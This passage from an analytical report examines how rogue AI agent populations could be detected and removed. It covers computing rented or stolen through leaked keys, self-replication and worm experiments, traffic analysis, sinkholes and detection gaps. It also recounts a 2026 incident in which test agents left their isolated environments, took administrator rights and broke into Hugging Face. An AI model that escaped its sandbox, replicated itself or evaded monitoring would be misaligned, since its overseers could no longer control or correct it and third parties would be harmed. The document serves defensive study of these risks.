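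A rogue population would rarely meet these conditions. Ten frontier systems of 72 GPUs each would stay below the threshold, and so would 700 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model. The customer would also need a parent company or headquarters in one of the listed countries, and the rule as written does not cover data centres inside the United States.

Still, the rule may have the useful side effect of giving data centres ownership records for customers it doesn't target, because a data centre can't tell which customers belong to a listed country without asking the others too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) suggests that suppliers and operators may need to know more about their customers' customers. It is uncertain how long the rule will last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)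 points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. Opponents can therefore argue that the department lacks the authority for the rule.

The EU's main digital laws have no equivalent of the 2024 proposal. The AI Act places duties on companies that develop, sell or use AI systems, and the NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Neither requires a cloud company to verify the identity of everyone who rents a GPU. The rules on payments are stricter. European banks must identify their customers, and since the end of 2024 cryptocurrency exchanges have had to send information about the payer and the recipient with a transfer.

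### Could cloud companies shut rogue copies out?

Governments may struggle to prevent rogue AIs from obtaining computing power by fraud, but legitimate rental might be easier to close off. Companies that rent out GPUs have premises and bank accounts, and they can refuse a customer. A growing population would also have to place more orders, which would give those companies more opportunities to notice something wrong.

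A rogue population could rent its computing power through orders that look ordinary. A machine with eight H100s is a standard product. EconoTimes' sample of one week's advertised prices covered 34 providers, and Newcomer mentions a price index that draws on around 100 sources. The market is now so routine that S&P Global Energy has begun to publish daily prices for rented GPUs, as it does for natural gas. A population running on 1,000 GPUs would need 125 of these eight-GPU machines. Spread evenly over the 34 providers, that is fewer than four machines each, about what a small startup might rent.

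This reply seems right for small populations. Governments could require identity checks for every eight-GPU machine, but many more legitimate customers would have to go through them, which would cause more false alarms. The checks would also have to apply almost everywhere, since a few countries with weaker rules could supply a small population. The case for closing off rental is much stronger against a population that wants tens of thousands of GPUs, because few companies can supply that many and they tend to know their largest customers.

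Identity checks could help a clean-up even if they didn't prevent any rentals. Once investigators had identified one rogue account, they could search other companies' records for the same payer, identity document or phone number. Without those records, they would have to find each account separately.

### When a person pays the bill

Any copy running on rented hardware leaves a payment record, because somebody has to pay for the machine. The hardest case for a search is when a real person pays with their own money. The name is genuine, the card is valid and the customer passes every check, so nothing about the payment looks suspicious. Investigators can learn from it that someone rented a machine, but not whether the agent running there is rogue.

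Some people might knowingly pay for an AI's server because they believe it deserves to survive or find it useful. A copy that its host can switch off is not strictly part of a rogue population, but a clean-up team would still have to look for it, because the host may refuse to switch it off and the copy could move elsewhere if the host changed their mind.

Other hosts might not know they are running a rogue copy. Someone could set up an agent for a real task, stop paying attention, and go on paying the subscription. Bollinger and colleagues found that people review an agent's work less critically once it has proved useful, and lose track of what it has done. A household would soon notice a bill of $75 a day, but a company that already spends thousands on cloud services might not. An agent on the host's own computer has no cloud bill, but one GPU running constantly at full power would add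 about $1,600 a year to the electricity bill, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. A copy that ran for an hour a day would add about $65.

In these cases, the host is a potential witness, who may talk to a friend, ask for help online, or come forward after a public appeal. Suppose, for illustration, that each host independently has a 5% chance of coming to investigators' attention in a given year. With 100 hosts, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. With a single host, the chance is 5% in one year and about 40% over ten years. A population that depended on many willing or careless people would probably be discovered, but one copy with one loyal host could go unnoticed for a very long time.

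## Stolen computing power and stolen credentials

A copy that steals its computing power makes no payment for investigators to follow. It leaves most of its traces with the person or company it steals from. The victim's bill goes up, processors are busy when nobody should be using them, and the account history shows logins from unfamiliar places or keys that no employee remembers creating.

Criminals steal access to large language models (LLMs) often enough that the practice has a name, LLMjacking. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) dates the practice to May 2024 and describes an industrialised criminal market by February 2026. Punto Informatico's *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali* describes two kinds of victim: the owner of the hijacked model, who pays for the computing, and the owners of other servers, who have their passwords stolen or their machines used to mine cryptocurrency.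 A clean-up team would care most about the model's owner, because a rogue agent that relies on stolen access to a model can't run without that access.

### What the victim can see

| What the copy steals | What the victim may notice | Who else holds a record |
|---|---|---|
| Key to an inference provider | Higher bill, requests from unfamiliar addresses | The provider |
| Cloud account | Higher bill, new machines, new users or keys | The cloud company |
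| Server with GPUs | Busy GPUs, missing memory, very large new files | The electricity supplier or data centre |
| Model server left open to the internet | Slower answers, unfamiliar requests | Often nobody |

The less a victim normally spends, the easier the theft is to notice on the bill. At Nebius's October price of $4.50 an hour, one stolen H100 would add $3,240 in a 30-day month. A startup that usually pays $5,000 a month for cloud services would see its bill rise by 65%. For a company that pays $1 million, the rise would be 0.3%, which is well within normal variation, so somebody would have to check individual machines to find the theft. Human thieves often run up much larger bills. Sysdig, a cloud security firm, estimated in 2024 that a thief who ran AI models on a stolen cloud account could cost the owner more than $46,000 a day.

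### Revoking a stolen key

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so the provider knows which account to charge. Anyone who has the string can use the account. The owner may discover the theft from a spending alert or an invoice. The provider may also notice that a key normally used from one office is being used from several countries. Some companies also search public code for keys that programmers published by accident.

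Once the owner or provider revokes the key, an agent that relied on it immediately loses access to its model, although its harness may still be running somewhere. If the harness keeps trying the revoked key, the provider's log will show the failed requests and the addresses they came from. A clean-up team should ask for these records, since they show that something still has the key.

A stolen cloud account takes more work to recover. Machines that the thief has already started keep running after the owner revokes the original key, and the thief may have created other keys. The owner has to go through the account history and remove all of these machines and keys.

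Revocation also forces the agent to steal again. If each stolen key lasts 14 days, an agent needs 26 a year. If investigators recognise one theft in a hundred as the work of a rogue AI, their chance of recognising at least one of the 26 is 1 − 0.99^26, or 23%. For ten agents that steal separately, it is 93%. If the ten share keys, there are still only 26 thefts, but each bill is ten times as large.

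This argument is weaker if some keys last much longer than others. Suppose that nine stolen keys in ten last 10 days and the tenth lasts a year because nobody checks the account. An agent that replaces each key when it fails would need only about eight a year, and would spend 80% of its time on the long-lasting ones. Most complaints would come from victims who check their accounts, so a clean-up team that relied on complaints would miss most of the surviving agents, which would be using accounts that nobody checks. The team would also have to get the owners of apparently quiet accounts to check them.

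### The agent in Symantec's honeypot

In the summer of 2026, the security firm Symantec caught an agent designed to run on other people's models. Symantec had set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent it their full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out (Help Net Security, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, 2026). The instructions came with about 74 tools. The model was supposed to look for new targets, steal data and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The operators called this "Skynet" mode, and headlines used that name for the agent.

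This agent is a useful model of how a rogue AI population might survive by stealing inference, though it was not one itself, since people built and launched it to make money. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's view that the tools for finding more leaked keys and open models were meant to let the agent sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next." Its designers seem to have expected to lose access regularly and to need replacements.

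The honeypot received more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses between its setup and 21 October, when Symantec published its report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). Most of these were searches for open models, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for exposed configuration files, not attacks by Skynet. Help Net Security describes only two requests in detail. One contained the instructions, and the other came a day later from a different address and contained a disguised script for installing a miner.

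Nobody can work out the number of attackers from the number of addresses, because one attacker can use many. A few addresses can also send a great many requests. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that, in an earlier campaign against decoys run by the security firm GreyNoise, two addresses contacted AI services tens of thousands of times.

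TechRadar notes that Symantec's report doesn't say how many attackers there were or how many victims Skynet compromised. The honeypot ran none of the agent's tools, so 100,000 steps is a limit the operators set, not a count of the steps the agent took. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, which cites The Register, says the researchers have no evidence of large-scale attacks with the tool. The evidence therefore doesn't support TechRadar's description of the campaign as "rather widespread".

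Symantec learned so much from one request because, like an inference provider, it received the agent's instructions. Most victims monitor their servers less closely than the operators of a honeypot do. Early in 2026, SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). Someone who has left a server open by mistake is unlikely to be reading the requests it receives.

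Victims who notice the theft will usually blame a human criminal, and usually correctly. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. The thieves resold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, while the victims paid full price. Because such thefts are so common, the owner of one stolen key has little reason to do more than revoke it. The theft is on record, but nobody investigates whether a person was behind it. Providers could keep the requests made with stolen keys so that investigators can later compare cases that victims thought were unrelated.

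### Replication onto stolen machines

A copy with its own weights doesn't need a key, but it needs a machine that can run them. In 2026, two groups tested whether agents could take over other machines and install copies there. In both experiments, people started the agents and gave them the goal.

In tests by Air and colleagues, a 122-billion-parameter model installed a working replica in 19% of runs against the first server in a chain, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, excluding runs in which it refused. The main difficulty came after the break-in. The model gained full control of the first server in 64% of runs, but in half of those it never started the second agent that was supposed to do the copying. Some of the second agents then failed to find or transfer the weights. Every run that transferred the weights produced a working replica.

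A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes and involved moving about 119 GB of weights. Air and colleagues list the traces a defender might see, including the large transfer, unusual GPU use and new inference software. They add that these could be hard to recognise because the agents carried out the transfer and set-up differently from run to run, and because ordinary AI work also involves large transfers and busy GPUs.

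In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. The University of Toronto-led group released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single A100 GPU. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and got a copy of itself running on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but when one copy failed, others tried the same machine again.

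Both groups made the task much easier than it would be on a real network by planting at least one weakness in every target and leaving out active defences such as intrusion detection. Air and colleagues also gave each target suitable GPUs, and they think finding vulnerable servers with such hardware would probably be the main obstacle in reality. In Guan and colleagues' main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so the copies didn't have to install the model. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the full process succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The results are good evidence that these models can do each step, but they don't measure what share of real networks a worm would get into.

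Only five of the 33 machines were designated as GPU machines, and copies of the worm elsewhere had to send their requests to a machine that could run the model. On a real network built this way, switching off the GPU machines would leave the other copies unable to plan anything until those copies found another model. Defenders would still have to remove the harnesses.

Guan and colleagues describe several "behavioural signatures" of their worm, such as new login keys on each machine and the same credentials used on many machines. They deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and warn that another worm might not leave these patterns. In the strict sense, these patterns are traces rather than signatures, while the load on the GPUs is a signature.

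The worm could change its code after taking over a machine, so the researchers didn't trust its logs and also checked each machine directly. Investigators would have the same problem with any server an intruder controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the mining script in Symantec's honeypot was also meant to erase logs. A cloud company's usage records or an electricity meter are better evidence, because controlling the server doesn't give the intruder access to them.

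### How long intrusions last before anyone notices

Security firms measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before being discovered. The median in cases that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers.

The 14-day median probably underestimates how long a copy that only tries to keep running would go undiscovered. It includes ransomware attacks, in which intruders reveal themselves by demanding money. Attackers informed the victim themselves in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases, which a hidden copy would have no reason to do. The median also covers only intrusions that someone discovered, and including the rest would presumably make it longer.

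A copy that runs its own model needs a lot of computing power, while a spy can read documents using very little, so the copy should be easier to notice than a spy on the same network. For a single stolen server, 14 to 122 days seems a reasonable guess for how long it would take to discover an intruder, with some cases lasting much longer. Discovering that the intruder is an AI with nobody in charge could take longer still.

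Long delays in detection also lead to lost evidence. Mandiant found that intrusions with one stealthy backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continued access, lasted 393 days on average, while organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. By the time an organisation discovered an intrusion of average length, its logs from the first 300 days were gone. It could remove the intruder it had found but couldn't tell how the intruder had got in or where else it had been.

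Some of these intruders hid on routers and other network devices, which usually can't run security software. *M-Trends 2026* reports that the backdoor they installed there routinely survives standard clean-ups and restarts (Kutscher, 2026). Such a device is far too small to run a large model, but it might hold a harness that sends requests to a model elsewhere. A company that reinstalled all its servers but ignored its routers could therefore miss an agent.

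Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half its network, which they point out gives defenders more time than a conventional worm would. But more than half of Mandiant's cases lasted longer than the seven-day experiment. A worm that attacks dozens of machines should still attract attention sooner than a typical intruder, at least where someone is monitoring the network.

Delays can also be long when the victim has excellent records and has already noticed something odd. According to US prosecutors, Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, used false company names between January and August 2021 to obtain more than $3.5 million of computing power from two cloud companies, and mined almost $1 million of cryptocurrency with it. When the companies asked about his unusual usage and unpaid bills, he delayed them with explanations. A model that writes fluent emails could presumably do the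 same, so a plausible answer from a customer should not be enough to close an inquiry.

### Is a model easier to notice than a miner?

Hidden cryptocurrency miners are the closest precedent for a copy on a stolen machine, and defenders have a lot of experience with them. Of 50 hijacked cloud machines that Google examined in 2021, 86% were mining cryptocurrency. Miners now turn up on AI infrastructure too. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes one that the firm noticed in June 2026 on a cloud machine that seemed to serve as a gateway to AI models. Typical signs of a miner are steady processor use and repeated connections to a mining pool, a service through which miners combine their work.

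A large model's size makes it harder to overlook than a miner. The 27-billion-parameter model's weights take up 54 GB, while a mining program takes up a few megabytes. The weights also occupy GPU memory whenever the model is loaded, even if it is idle. The owner of an 80 GB A100 who tried to start a job would find two-thirds of the memory already in use. Many miners run on ordinary processors, but a large model needs expensive GPUs, and their owners tend to check how they are being used.

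A machine's activity over time is weaker evidence of a copy than of a miner. A miner usually runs around the clock because it earns money only while it is calculating, whereas a copy may have long idle periods. Some miners also limit their activity, though, and Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes one aimed at AI servers that kept its processor use low to avoid attention. A copy also doesn't need to contact a mining pool, and an open-weight model wouldn't normally trigger security software that recognises common mining programs, because it is a legitimate file that thousands of companies use.

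So a copy should be easier to notice than a miner on a machine that isn't supposed to run AI, but harder to notice on an AI server. The server's owner can check for one by comparing the models loaded in GPU memory with a list of those that should be there. This takes minutes if the list exists, and the owner should preferably use tools that the intruder could not have altered. Outsiders would need the owner's help. But only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, as Air and colleagues note, so a clean-up team looking for large models would have far fewer owners to ask than one looking for miners.

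## Network traffic

Outsiders who can't get a server's owner to check it may still be able to watch its connections. Internet providers, data centres and company network administrators can record the traffic they handle. Nearly all of it is encrypted, so they can't read the content, but they can see the addresses at both ends, how much data passes in each direction, and when. Copies can produce four kinds of traffic: transfers of weights to new machines, calls to inference providers, messages to each other, and actions on other people's systems.

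### Moving the weights

The 27-billion-parameter model's weights take up 54 GB, or 432 gigabits, so moving them over a connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) takes at least 432 seconds. The table gives minimum transfer times for this model, Air and colleagues' largest open-weight model (119 GB), and GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter.

| Connection speed | 54 GB | 119 GB | 744 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
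| 20 Mbit/s (many home uploads) | 6 hours | 13 hours | 3.4 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 72 minutes | 2.6 hours | 17 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s (data centres) | 43 seconds | 95 seconds | 10 minutes |

Many network operators keep flow records, which list the addresses, times and volumes of connections but not their content. Large networks often record only a sample of packets, say one in 1,000. A 54 GB transfer takes 36 million packets at about 1,500 bytes each, so around 36,000 of them would be in the sample. The operator's flow records would almost certainly include the transfer.

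A 54 GB transfer would be harder to recognise as an AI copy, because a large video game can be the same size and companies send bigger backups every night. The direction of the transfer helps identify it in homes, since households often download 54 GB but seldom upload that much. Direction helps much less in data centres.

Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of sending the weights. They had worked out, without any suggestion, that it was publicly available there. An observer would see an ordinary download from a popular website, and no large transfer would link the new copy to the old one.

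A copy also has to transfer its weights only once. If it did so long before a clean-up began, the transfer may predate the oldest flow records. Watching for large transfers is therefore a good way to learn whether a population is growing, but it works poorly for finding copies that stay where they are.

### Calls to an inference provider

An agent that buys or steals inference produces much less traffic, but the traffic is ongoing. At four characters per token, the highly active agent in Bollinger and colleagues, with 5 million output tokens a day, would receive about 20 MB of text daily. It would take more than seven years to receive as much data as one transfer of the 27-billion-parameter model. The text it sends and the formatting and protocol data added to each message could multiply the total several times, but the volume still wouldn't stand out.

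Before a program connects to a provider, it usually looks up the provider's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Someone who can see these lookups can often tell that a machine is calling a language model. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how companies could find agents that employees run without approval, describes several gaps in this kind of monitoring. Some providers share a content delivery network with unrelated websites. An agent may also reach its model through an aggregator, which resells many companies' models, or through a relay whose name has nothing to do with AI. And an observer on the network can't see which program on the machine opened the connection.

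Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone can't distinguish an agent from ordinary software. A program that installs software, for example, contacts a remote service and runs commands just as an agent does. They use the term "behavioural twin" for a program that does the same things as an agent but with a non-AI service. They ran 12 artificial agents on one Windows computer alongside twins and other harmless programs, and repeated the test five times. Two detection rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks what service a program contacts, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

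When a provider used a shared content delivery network, the detector could identify the connection only for the one to five minutes that the computer stored the provider's name. A single scan caught an intermittent agent only about a third of the time. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight hourly scans would catch the agent with probability 1 − (2/3)^8, or 96%. But the detector runs on the computer itself, so a clean-up team would need the owner's cooperation to use it.

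### What the size and timing of messages show

Language models write one token at a time, and many services send each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption adds a roughly constant amount to the length of each message, so an observer who can't read the answer can still see a sequence of message sizes and pauses that depends on what the model wrote and how fast.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these sequences to infer what people were asking about. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering ones. They then projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated questions for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the models, they expected a classifier to find 5% to 20%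 of the money laundering questions with no false alarms.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to identify models from their traffic. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open-weight models on their own server and picked the right model 97.7% of the time. With 20 models to choose from, accuracy was 92.2%. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy more, from 93.2% to 69.5%.

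They also recorded the traffic of teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, and could identify the task in up to 90.7% of cases. With traffic from only one member of the team, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on the team's structure. When they trained the classifier on teams with one structure and tested it on teams with another, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. The last result matters most for a clean-up, because investigators wouldn't know in advance how a rogue team was structured.

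Individual agents can have recognisable traffic too. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to tell 50 agents apart, with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The median score stayed above 0.80 when they included agents the classifier had not seen in training. They could also identify the type of task an agent was doing, such as searching the web or generating an image, with 94.1% accuracy.

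These experiments are good evidence that an observer who has already found an agent can learn a lot from its encrypted traffic, but much weaker evidence that the observer could find it in the first place. All the traffic in the tests by McDonald and Bar Or and by Pouryousef and colleagues came from language models, whereas an internet provider would have to separate that traffic from everything else its customers do online. None of the classifiers was designed to recognise rogue agents. If a rogue agent and a law firm use the same model for similar work, their traffic may look the same. The methods may also become less accurate, because some model providers have added countermeasures to protect their customers' privacy.

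More realistically, investigators who had seized a copy could record its traffic and look for the same pattern on networks where they already suspected that other copies were running.

### Messages between copies

Copies that work together have to exchange messages, as the agents in July's intrusion at Hugging Face did through a message board. But a message can be a few hundred bytes of text sent through a service that millions of people use, such as email or shared documents. Someone monitoring the network would see only a connection to that service. The company that runs the service can see the accounts and often the messages, so investigators would learn more from its records than from the traffic.

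A model divided over several devices is much easier to detect, because the devices must communicate constantly to run it. Suppose each of the 15 TV boxes in Zhou and Freeman's test passes 4,000 two-byte numbers to the next box for every token. At 0.39 tokens a second, each connection would carry 8 KB every 2.6 seconds, or about 270 MB a day. If the boxes were in different homes, internet providers could look for TV boxes that regularly exchange small bursts of data with other customers' TV boxes. They would get some false alarms, since a few video services also pass data between viewers' devices.

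### Actions on other people's systems

When an agent fills in a form or logs in to an account, the website's operator can read the request even if the connection is encrypted. The operator can also record the address the request came from, but still has to work out who or what sent it.

Operators have often treated requests from home connections as human and requests from data centres as automated. Legitimate agents are making this rule less useful. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports figures from the bot-detection company DataDome on a sample of traffic from Meta's personal agent, Muse. In that sample, 99.3% of requests came from cloud companies and content delivery networks, and 8.9% went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. A rogue agent that opened accounts and filled in forms from a rented server would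 therefore look much like an assistant acting for its owner.

Attempts to break into computers at random are easier to recognise. Researchers monitor large ranges of unused internet addresses, and since nobody has a good reason to contact these, almost any attempt to do so is worth examining. If a range covers one in 256 of all addresses, an agent that tries addresses at random will hit it after 256 attempts on average. This monitoring wouldn't detect an agent that contacts only websites it has business with.

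Bollinger and colleagues point out that when an agent runs on local hardware, reports from people who dealt with it may be the only record visible from outside. Such a report depends on someone noticing something odd and bothering to report it. No government or company has committed to investigating these reports.

### How much of the web is bots

Investigators would have to find rogue agents among a very large number of legitimate ones. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, put the bots' share of webpage requests at 57.5% in June 2026. The French technology group Thales put bot traffic at 53% and believes bots overtook people in 2023. The figures differ partly because no company can see the whole web and there is no standard way to measure bot traffic. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince,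 called the data rough, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*.

Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) presents 2026 as the first year in which most traffic was not human, but that depends on what counts as traffic. TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025) cites earlier Cloudflare data in which non-AI bots already made half of all requests for web pages, more than people did.

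Whichever figure is right, learning that a request came from a bot rules out less than half of the traffic, and even that is hard to establish. In *Bots outnumber humans online* (Ma and Wong, 2026), Avani Wildani, Cloudflare's former head of AI research, says that telling bot traffic from human traffic is "a constant struggle" across the industry. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which bot detectors wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic, and notes that agents that browse like people often get past them.

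Traffic totals are too large to help find rogue copies in any case. Cloudflare handled more than 129 million requests a second at its peak in 2025. If 10,000 rogue agents each made a request every ten seconds and all of them went through Cloudflare, they would account for less than 0.001% of that peak. As with electricity, a search would have to start from particular machines, accounts or addresses.

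### Are calls to inference providers the best lead?

An agent's network traffic depends on how it gets its inference. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that monitoring traffic to inference providers' addresses is "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." But they also found that an agent running entirely on local hardware leaves almost nothing for outsiders to see.

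| Where the agent's model runs | Traffic from using the model | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| At an inference provider | Calls to a known address | The provider, or the network the harness is on |
| On someone else's open server | Calls to an address on no list of providers | The server's owner or internet provider |
| On several devices at once | Constant exchanges between them | The devices' internet providers |
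| On the agent's own machine | None | Nobody outside the machine |

The director's advice works best for agents that depend on frontier models whose developers keep the weights private. For open-weight models, there are many more places to watch. Canale and Soulis's catalogue has 184 entries for services through which a program can reach a language model, and their detector still missed undeclared relays.

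Even a complete list wouldn't identify rogue agents, because many legitimate programs make the same calls. Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone is not a reliable sign and that only unusual scale or timing would stand out. The calls are most useful as a lead when they come from machines that have no reason to make them, such as a hospital's database server or an office router. A network administrator could check for such calls with existing technology.

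An agent with its own weights doesn't make such calls. Several of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees doubted that this mattered much yet. A software engineer called local models on consumer hardware under $5,000 "really not that smart", and expected rising memory prices to push capable AI further towards the large cloud companies.

The replication tests by Air and colleagues are evidence against relying on this. Their 27-billion-parameter model produced working replicas as often as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026 and is available only through a provider. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-5.4 had to install a larger model, and equal success at one task doesn't make the two models equally capable. But for that task, an agent no longer needed a provider to do as well as GPT-5.4. As small open-weight models improve, agents will be able to do more without making the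 calls that the director wants to monitor.

A clean-up could also leave a larger share of agents with their own weights, because they are harder to find than agents that use providers. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, half of each kind. Investigators who monitor traffic find 90% of the agents that use providers and 5% of the others, 475 in all. Of the 525 that remain, 475 have their own weights. A second search with the same methods would find only about 69. The investigators might conclude from this drop that the population was nearly gone, although about 456 agents would still be running.

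### Sinkholes

Defenders have one well-tested way to count machines they can't inspect. Many malicious programs regularly contact a server for instructions. If defenders take over the server's name or address, the infected machines instead contact a server the defenders control, called a sinkhole. Defenders have used sinkholes to count machines infected with Conficker and PlugX, two malware populations that kept running after their operators stopped controlling them.

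Conficker is a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Its early versions used the date to generate 250 server names each day and tried to contact them. The operators needed to register only one of these names to regain control. But researchers who had analysed the code could calculate the same names in advance, and a coalition called the Conficker Working Group registered or blocked them. A later version generated 50,000 names a day, and the coalition needed the help of registries for more than 100 top-level domains, such as those of individual countries.

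Defenders prevented Conficker's operators from using the infected machines, and the operators eventually abandoned the worm. The machines went on calling the sinkhole, so defenders could still count them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the sinkhole's logs. Conficker had infected millions of machines at its height, and nearly a million were still infected six years after the sinkhole began. National centres that helped people clean their computers made no visible difference, and infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

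Chinese state-backed hackers have for years used a program called PlugX to control other people's computers. One version copied itself onto USB drives and spread far beyond its original targets. It contacted a fixed IP address, which its operators later abandoned. In September 2023 the French security firm Sekoia acquired the address for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 other IP addresses contacted it each day, and about 2.5 million did so over six months.

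Both figures count addresses, not infected machines. Computers in an office often share one address, which makes the count too low, while a home computer's address may change many times in six months, which makes it too high. The daily figure is probably closer to the true number of machines because addresses have less time to change.

PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and whoever controlled the address could send it. Sekoia left it to national authorities to decide whether to send the command. France began removals in July 2024, and by January 2025 the FBI, acting under court warrants, had deleted the program from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Removal was much easier than with Conficker because the owners didn't have to do anything. But the command couldn't reach machines that were offline, and an infected USB drive could start the infection again.

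Both counts were possible because the programs kept contacting addresses that defenders could predict and take over. Some rogue AI copies might do the same if they depended on a fixed coordinating server, or if their harnesses kept trying a closed account at an inference provider, whose log would then work like a sinkhole. But Conficker and PlugX could only follow the instructions already in their code, while an agent that loses contact with one service may be able to look for another. A copy with its own weights may not have an address to contact at all, so a sinkhole's count could fall to zero while copies were still running.

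### Copies that never communicate

It is debatable whether copies that never contact each other form a population. Ecologists usually use the word for organisms of one species that live in the same area and can interact. By that standard, a hundred copies on unconnected machines would be a hundred separate cases. For a clean-up, it makes more sense to count them together, because the team has to find every copy that is beyond human control.

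Investigators who found an isolated copy would learn little about where to look next, because it would hold no list of the others. By contrast, police who seize the server that controls a network of hacked machines may get a list of all of them. But isolated copies also can't share money, warn each other or arrange to replace the ones that stop. If a fifth of them stopped each year because of hardware failures, unpaid bills or discovery, and none replicated, about 11 out of 100 would be left after ten years and one after twenty.

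Copies that run the same weights may also behave alike even if they never contact each other. A machine learning engineer suggested to Bollinger and colleagues that agents might favour certain domain names or cloud providers, or have odd habits such as putting emojis in a system's health checks. Investigators who had found one copy could search for the same habits elsewhere. The idea comes from one interview and still needs testing. Legitimate agents that run the same model would probably share many of the habits.

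## What the escaped agents of 2026 left behind and how late it was noticed

So far, the evidence about what defenders notice has come mostly from experiments, human criminals and ordinary malware. The incidents of 2026 add records of AI agents acting on other organisations' systems without permission. The break-in at Hugging Face left the most evidence, and the victim, the developer and a team of outside investigators published accounts of it.

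Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, and a technical timeline followed on 27 July. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day and described what the three had found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they could examine the period from 7 to 13 July. Their own text says the period began on 26 June, but nearly all their data is from 7 July or later. The main source for earlier and later events at OpenAI is the company's investigation of itself, with the security firm CrowdStrike checking key findings.

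### Three months of activity

The agents were supposed to work alone in isolated environments. Some were in training, and others were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. They shared an internal service that stored software packages for them to install. The dates below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Earliest known file that an agent left in the package store |
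| 12 May | First note from one agent to others, asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | First internet access through the store |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | The store breaks down under the agents' activity |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt store online |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
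| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

Published accounts differ on some of these dates, often because they describe different events. OpenAI's report lists the agents reaching outside websites on 26 May, but its introduction dates their internet access from 8 July, when they first succeeded after the rebuild.

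OpenAI also dates the first entry on the new message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues say an agent founded the board at about 23:00. They add that this agent had discovered the method seven hours before posting its first message, so OpenAI is probably giving the time of a test entry.

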